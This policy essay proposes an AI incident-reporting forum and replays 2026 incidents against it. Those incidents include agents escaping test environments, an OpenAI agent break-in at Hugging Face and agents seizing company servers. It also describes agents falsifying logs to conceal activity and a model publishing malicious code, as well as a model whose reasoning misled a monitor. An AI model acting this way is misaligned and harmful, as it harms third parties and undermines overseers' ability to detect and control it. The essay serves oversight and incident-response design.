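### "Act or explain" in European finance

A request to restrict a system achieves little if the company can ignore it. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which the EU created after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for dangers to the whole financial system, has a similar weakness, because it cannot order anyone to do anything. Its founding regulation of 2010 gives it a procedure known as "act or explain":

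1. The ESRB's General Board, whose voting members include the governors of national central banks, identifies a serious risk. It can issue a warning or, by a two-thirds majority, a recommendation with a timetable.
2. It sends the recommendation to the bodies that can act, such as a government or national supervisor, and informs the EU's Council and Commission.
3. Those bodies report what they have done and must justify any inaction.
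4. Assessors grade each response on a scale from fully compliant to non-compliant. They can also accept an explanation for inaction as sufficient.
5. If the response is inadequate, the ESRB informs the body concerned and the Council. If the recommendation was public, the European Parliament can invite the ESRB's chair to discuss the matter.

Publication is a separate decision that also needs a two-thirds majority. The ESRB informs the Council beforehand, and the bodies it addresses have a chance to respond.

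The ESRB followed this procedure with Austria's housing market. In November 2016 it issued a warning, which did not require a formal answer, and in 2018 Austria adopted lending guidelines that banks were free to ignore. In December 2021 the ESRB recommended binding limits. From August 2022, Austria generally capped new mortgages at 90% of the property's value, repayments at 40% of the borrower's net income, and terms at 35 years.

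Austria therefore did what the ESRB had asked on this central point within about eight months of the recommendation, but nearly six years after the warning. It let the limits expire in mid-2025. The ESRB deserves only part of the credit, because Austrian authorities had their own concerns about mortgage lending. Still, the recommendation, unlike the earlier warning, required a response.

An AI forum would have to change four things about the ESRB's process. The ESRB mostly addresses public authorities, which have a legal duty to reply, whereas AI developers have no such duty to a forum. Members could accept one by contract, but only a law could bind developers that had not joined. Deadlines would have to be in hours or days instead of months. An outside evaluator should grade the answers, because a committee of members would be judging its competitors. The forum would also need someone to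 notify when an answer was inadequate. It could notify the accountable official first, then a congressional committee if the company still refused to give reasons.

The grader would also need a standard for judging explanations. "We are investigating" would not meet it. A developer that declined to cut off its whole model could meet it by showing that it had cancelled the stolen password and that the hosting company had confirmed the agent was gone. The procedure can only force an answer, so a developer willing to defend a bad decision in public could still carry on until a regulator with legal powers stepped in.

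### Escalation across borders

#### The US–China channel

Suppose an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese power company during a test. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. An official who could quickly call the other side might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding.

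Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalize it. On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue now existed and that the US had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (The Straits Times, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Five days later, the White House announced that they had agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

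The dialogue has begun. According to the state-run Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead it and that the two sides had held a first session. The channel is further behind, as Bessent still spoke of "establishing" it on November 10 (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from Russian state media).

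Trump and Xi met again later that month. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details. As of about November 21, neither government appeared to have said that the incident channel was working, who would answer it, or what counted as an incident.

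Experts disagree about the threshold for notifying the other country. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorized access to websites in either country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would have led to many calls in the summer of 2026, but waiting for the kind of harm Chan describes might delay a call until patients were in danger. Triolo's lower threshold is better for a line between technical staff, with calls to national leaders reserved for extreme cases such as an agent in a nuclear command system.

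Triolo also thinks both countries first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. He is right about the order, because a government cannot warn another about an intrusion it does not know about.

A caller could also lie and describe a deliberate attack as an accident. The first message should therefore include facts the other side can check and use, such as the internet addresses involved, the stolen account and how to cut off the agent. If the intrusion stops when the caller says it will, the claim of an accident becomes more believable, though not certain.

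#### The Paris declaration

Unlike the US–China channel, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security includes companies. On November 9, 2026, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it with executives from ten AI companies, according to a Canadian government statement reported in Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026). The signatories include OpenAI and Hugging Face, the two companies involved in the summer's best-known break-in. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

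The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models, industry-wide accountability, and better information sharing. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that the promise to share information includes "early warning systems" for "serious cyber and AI control incidents". Companies also agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when necessary to stop harm from spreading.

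None of this is binding. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties (Libnanews (2026)), and early accounts do not identify an office that would receive a warning. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar at the University of Ottawa, supported the declaration's contents but told Global News that it would not work without people to follow up. To partly address his concern, each signatory could publish a contact available at all hours, and the group could test the list with a practice alert.

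Some warnings will come from outside AI companies. Developers' systems gave no sign of some state-run influence campaigns, so Gomez and Machado recommend agreeing in advance how to work with the institutions that already look for such campaigns. Before a campaign starts, intelligence agencies and election authorities need to know whom to call in another country.

### Public warnings and the people harmed

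A public warning can make an incident worse. If the forum announced that a popular testing tool lets agents reach the internet, criminals could exploit the flaw before anyone repaired it. To prevent this in software security, the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that handles reports of software flaws, normally waits 45 days before publishing a flaw so that the maker has time to fix it. That wait would be far too long if an agent was already using the flaw.

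The forum could also accuse the wrong company. Anyone can build an agent on an open-weight model, so the model's developer may have had nothing to do with an attack. Falsified logs can also mislead investigators, and VOA cites a Reuters report that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in tried to conceal their activity this way. If the official named companies whenever the evidence seemed 80% certain, about one accusation in five would be wrong, and a correction would probably reach fewer people than the accusation.

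The official can avoid much of this danger by telling people how to protect themselves without saying who is to blame. Customers can change a password, for example, without knowing who stole it. The official should name a company only after the company confirms its role or records from two independent sources identify it. The secretariat also doesn't need to issue a public warning if it can reach everyone at risk privately. It could call 40 affected customers in a day, but it could not find everyone who had downloaded a faulty program.

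Silence is just as dangerous for people already harmed. An organization that does not know about a breach cannot cut off the intruder or tell patients that someone may have seen their records. Australia waited 84 days to hear from OpenAI. The secretariat should therefore tell the affected organization as soon as it has a credible match, rather than treating this as a step on the ladder or waiting for the official's permission or the developer's explanation. In the hypothetical case, it would give the hosting company the suspicious address and the name of the account, say that the cause was still uncertain, and call again when it knew more.

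## How the design would have handled the incidents of 2026

In the AI incidents of 2026 whose dates are known, the longest delay usually came before the developer noticed anything. A forum receives only what somebody has seen, so it could have saved time in some of these cases but not all.

The best dates come from the developers' own disclosures. OpenAI's technical report covers the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three breaches during tests. A later assessment by Anthropic added a fourth. The dates for the visa applications and the police tip come from the State Department and the Philadelphia police, as reported in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). The Google and Medicare rows are based on the TechRadar commentary and are less certain.

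| Event | When it occurred | When the developer noticed | When those affected were told | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Hugging Face detected it that week and learned of OpenAI's role on July 20 | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 |
| Three Anthropic test breaches | From April | July 24 | July 27, though Anthropic could not reach one organization | July 30 |
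| Fourth Anthropic test breach | January | August | Not given | After August 31 |
| Meta test breach | Not given | Not given | Not given | By August 7 |
| Google test breaches | May | Not given; confirmed after about four months | Not given | By October |
| Australian Medicare portal | Not given | Not given | 84 days after the breach | By October |
| Visa applications | 19 in August (year uncertain), one in May | Late September | October 8 | October 9 |
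| False police tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |

PJ Media dates the 19 visa applications to August 2025, while UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* gives only the month. Anthropic took more than 13 months to tell the State Department if PJ Media is right, or between five and ten weeks if the applications date from August 2026.

Anthropic took 72 days to notice the police tip and nine more to tell the police. It took at least 12 weeks to notice the earliest of its three test breaches from April onwards, but only three days to start notifying the organizations. The 84 days in the Medicare case can't be divided into time to notice and time to notify. A forum could have shortened that delay considerably if OpenAI noticed the breach early and was slow to tell Australia, but it would have made almost no difference if OpenAI noticed the breach in the twelfth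 week.

### Breaches in tests that shared a contractor

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organizations during tests with the same contractor, Irregular, a startup that evaluates AI models. All four of Anthropic's breaches happened in tests built by the same partner.

They also seem to have shared a cause, internet access left open by mistake. Irregular called the three developers' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. The firm later said that the public cases came from a single test scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that each of the first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The open connection therefore describes the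 common cause better than any one test does.

The break-in at Hugging Face does not belong in this group, because OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that OpenAI ran itself. But eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* listed it as the first of the vendor's incidents. A forum could easily make the same mistake if it grouped reports under a broad heading like "escaped from a test". It is unclear whether Google's breaches belong. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026) noted that Irregular lists Google as a customer, but that alone does not connect the firm with what Gemini did.

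#### When a second report could have revealed the link

If Anthropic had noticed its January breach within a few days and reported it, the April breach would have produced a second report naming the same contractor, Irregular. By the end of April, the secretariat could have asked Irregular's other clients to check their connections, nearly three months before Anthropic began its review on July 23. A careful secretariat could have asked them in January, after the first report, because a contractor that leaves one client's test open may have done the same for others.

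Anthropic had nothing to report until July 24, when it identified the first three breaches. It told Irregular on July 27 and named the firm publicly on July 30. Meta and OpenAI had confirmed their own cases by August 7. If Anthropic had reported to the forum on July 24, the secretariat could have alerted the other developers that day, up to six days before they could read the news. It is unknown whether the earlier alert would have prevented a breach, because Meta's and OpenAI's breaches have no published dates.

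The forum could have helped only if Anthropic's report named the contractor and the secretariat could find the contractor's other clients. Irregular declined to tell The Record whether any of those clients were affected. Developers would therefore have to tell the secretariat in advance which testing firms they use, in case a firm refuses to help.

The design would also have needed somebody to read the logs. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts, after the tests had finished. The victims were no better placed to raise the alarm, since neither of the two organizations Anthropic reached had detected the activity.

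One outside party, the public Python software repository PyPI, did have evidence of an incident. In one of the tests, Claude published a malicious package there, which ran on 15 systems in about an hour before PyPI's own defences removed it. The package would have looked like ordinary malware to PyPI, so a forum could have connected its removal with an AI test only if Anthropic had reported its part in the incident.

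The January breach is the clearest case here that a forum could not have helped with. Even Anthropic's first search, which covered 141,006 test runs, missed it. Staff found the relevant transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluation organization. Nobody is known to have noticed the breach before then, so there was no known warning to bring to a forum.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

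OpenAI noticed earlier signs of the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The middle column of the table comes from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The last column applies the illustrative design.

| Date | What the companies knew | What a forum could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | Record a near miss and ask other developers whether their agents leave one another messages |
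| June 27 | An alert led OpenAI's staff to similar activity in a cyber test, which they allowed to continue | Ask for the reason and keep the name of the server involved |
| July 5 | OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software server | Vote on whether to escalate before testing restarted on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the break-in, without knowing which model was behind it | Compare its records with OpenAI's |
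| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data | Put the two companies' investigators on one call |

OpenAI got another alert about its own systems on July 19 and at first saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and said that the name of OpenAI's server and the agents' outside storage account had appeared in its investigation. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its responsibility through this request to revoke credentials.

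#### Whether a common channel would have shortened attribution

A common channel would probably have sped up attribution by about four days. If OpenAI had filed its June 27 or July 5 record with the server's name, and Hugging Face had submitted its own records by July 16, the secretariat could have matched them that day instead of on July 20. If Hugging Face had reported as soon as it detected the intrusion, the channel might have saved as much as a week. Neither company has said when Hugging Face first found the server's name in its records, so the time saved could also have been smaller.

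This would have come too late to stop the break-in, which ended on July 13. But agents in OpenAI's own research systems were still active. On July 19 they gained control of a large group of the company's machines, and OpenAI did not stop the tests until after that day's alert. If a match on July 16 had led OpenAI to stop the tests at once, the agents would probably not have gained control of those machines. OpenAI could therefore have benefited most from faster attribution, which is a useful argument to put to any developer that thinks reporting only helps its rivals.

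Preventing the break-in would have been harder. Under the sample escalation rules, an assessor could have answered "yes" to two questions about the July 5 record, because the behaviour was unexpected and other companies run the same software. The warning could then have gone out by about July 7, when OpenAI restarted its cyber tests. But OpenAI had already made repairs and reported a flaw to the software's maker, so it might well have restarted them even with the warning. The forum would have helped most by asking about the message board. OpenAI says its importance was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response.

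All of this depends on OpenAI reporting events that its staff considered manageable. The people who decided on June 27 that they didn't need to stop the test probably wouldn't have thought the events worth reporting to a forum. They would have needed a rule to report any unexpected internet access or communication between agents, however unimportant it seemed. The record would also have had to contain the server's actual name, and Hugging Face would have needed somewhere to send its evidence. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but nothing suggests that the authorities had OpenAI records to compare with its report.

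OpenAI compiled its list of early signs after the event, and it acknowledges that the signs are clearer in hindsight. Outsiders have had little chance to check how clear they were at the time. METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out everything OpenAI noticed in May and June. A forum's reviewers should choose their own dates. Anthropic's later agreement with METR is better in this respect because it allows access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

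The same matching could help when an outsider suspects whose agent it has seen but can't prove it. For example, The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that the laboratory Transluce recorded a failed attack on the US Education Department's website by agents presumed to be OpenAI's. OpenAI could check its logs to confirm or rule out that the agents were its own.

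Faster matching would not have helped with the false police tip, because neither side had noticed it. The police website's spam filter caught the message before any investigator read it. Anthropic's review had started with cybersecurity tests and only later covered tests in which a model was supposed to use the internet. A forum could at most have encouraged a broader search from the start.

### Measuring prevention

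It is hard to show that a forum prevented an incident that never happened, so supporters may overestimate its effect and critics may underestimate it. Several metrics can help, but a forum that depends on members and officials for funding will be tempted to raise its scores without improving its work.

#### Warning time gained

The most direct measure is the time between the forum's warning and when the recipient would have learned of the danger anyway. In the Hugging Face replay, this is four days, from July 16 to July 20. The forum could inflate this to 55 days by counting from OpenAI's first observation on about May 26. It could also send a vague message every month about agents misusing passwords and later claim to have predicted any break-in.

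A warning's lead time should start only when the warning reaches someone who can act on it, and the warning should name the system at risk and a step to take. Somebody outside the forum should estimate when the recipient would otherwise have found out. That estimate will always be partly guesswork, so the forum should publish it as a range.

#### Share of later incidents held beforehand

A reviewer could also check, for every incident that became public in a year, whether the forum held a relevant record before the harm occurred. Five rows of the chronology show when the developer noticed. Among these, the developer is known to have seen an earlier sign only in the Hugging Face case, so even a forum with perfectly candid members would have held a record for just one of the five.

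That figure falls to one in seven, or 14%, if each of Anthropic's four breaches counts separately, and rises to one in four, or 25%, if they count as a single contractor problem. Irregular has already argued for grouping cases this way. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that the firm called the publicly known cases "not materially separate incidents" and gave no total. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

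The forum should publish both counts, by affected organization and by cause. It could still raise the share of incidents with a matching earlier record by collecting so many records that one resembles almost any later event. An earlier record should therefore count as a match only if it identifies the same model, system, contractor or flaw, and the reviewer should see only records whose dates nobody can change.

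#### False alarms

A forum can lower its count of false alarms by escalating less, or by labeling doubtful warnings "alerts" and leaving them out of the count. It should therefore report false alarms alongside the threats it missed.

A warning that works can also look like a false alarm, because no damage follows if the developer stops the agent in time. The reviewer should ask whether the warning's factual claim was true, such as whether the agent had a working password, and ignore whether harm followed.

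Reviewers also sometimes mistake real warnings for false positives. Anthropic found that its staff had done this with automated warnings about flawed training environments, which left those environments in use too long. The quarterly review of a sample of closed signals would catch some of these errors, as long as nobody reviews a signal they closed.

#### Contributions per member

Counting each member's reports would show who takes part, but a member can raise its count by reporting trivial faults or splitting one event into several. Even honest companies can count the same events differently. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six test runs, because four runs attacked the same organization. The baseline in the sponsored Lebanese article, about four incidents per 100,000 evaluations, seems to count runs, and counting incidents instead would halve it.

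The forum should count distinct events and publish the number of runs each member searched, because a large developer will find more events. It should also record how many of a member's reports led someone else to check or repair something. A member could inflate that number too, by getting a friendly company to thank it for a trivial report, so the secretariat should ask what the recipient changed.

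#### Time to feedback

The forum should measure the median time from a report to a decision with a reason. If it counted any reply, automatic receipts would bring the median down to a few seconds without giving the reporter any useful information.

Staff could still answer the easy reports quickly and leave the difficult ones for months without raising the median response time. If 60 of 100 reports get an answer in two days and the other 40 wait 90 days, the median is two days. The forum should also publish the time within which it answered 90% of reports, here 90 days, and include unanswered reports in the total.

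### Exercises with planted signals

Invented cases can test the whole forum, not just individual developers and assessors. An outside team could regularly plant three matching records like those in the hypothetical case, one each with a developer, a hosting company and an evaluator. The team would then check whether the forum connected the records and, if it didn't, where the signal was lost.

Seven steps lie between observing a signal and responding to it, and all of them must succeed. If each succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chain succeeds only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). If developers notice just 30% of signals and the other six steps still succeed 90% of the time, the chain succeeds 16% of the time. Making those six steps perfect would raise this to 30%, but doubling the share of signals that developers notice to 60% would raise it to 32%. The chronology suggests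 that noticing is the weak step, so exercises that start with a finished report to the secretariat would miss the main problem.

Anthropic has run a narrower test of this kind, checking whether its monitoring tools would have caught its own past incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but one set of tools that reviews a model's written reasoning after the event missed the PyPI case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Planted signals should therefore sometimes include a convincing but false explanation from the agent.

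A small number of exercises gives only a rough estimate of the forum's success rate. If the forum caught 12 of 20 planted signals in a year, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Twenty signals are enough to detect a forum that catches almost nothing, but too few to show a modest improvement from one year to the next.

Exercises are easy to game if members know the date or recognize the style. Staff will search their logs carefully that week and return to their normal habits afterwards. The organizers can also choose easy cases to get a good score for the annual report. An outside team should choose the cases and times, keep the same mix of difficulty each year, and include harmless oddities so that members can't score well by reporting everything.

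A more serious danger of frequent exercises is that an engineer may dismiss a real intrusion as another drill. Members should therefore treat every signal as real until the secretariat tells them otherwise. One person in the secretariat, who takes no part in judging signals, should hold the list of planted cases. That person would end an exercise before anyone shut down a working system or called the White House, then remove the invented records so they didn't distort later counts.
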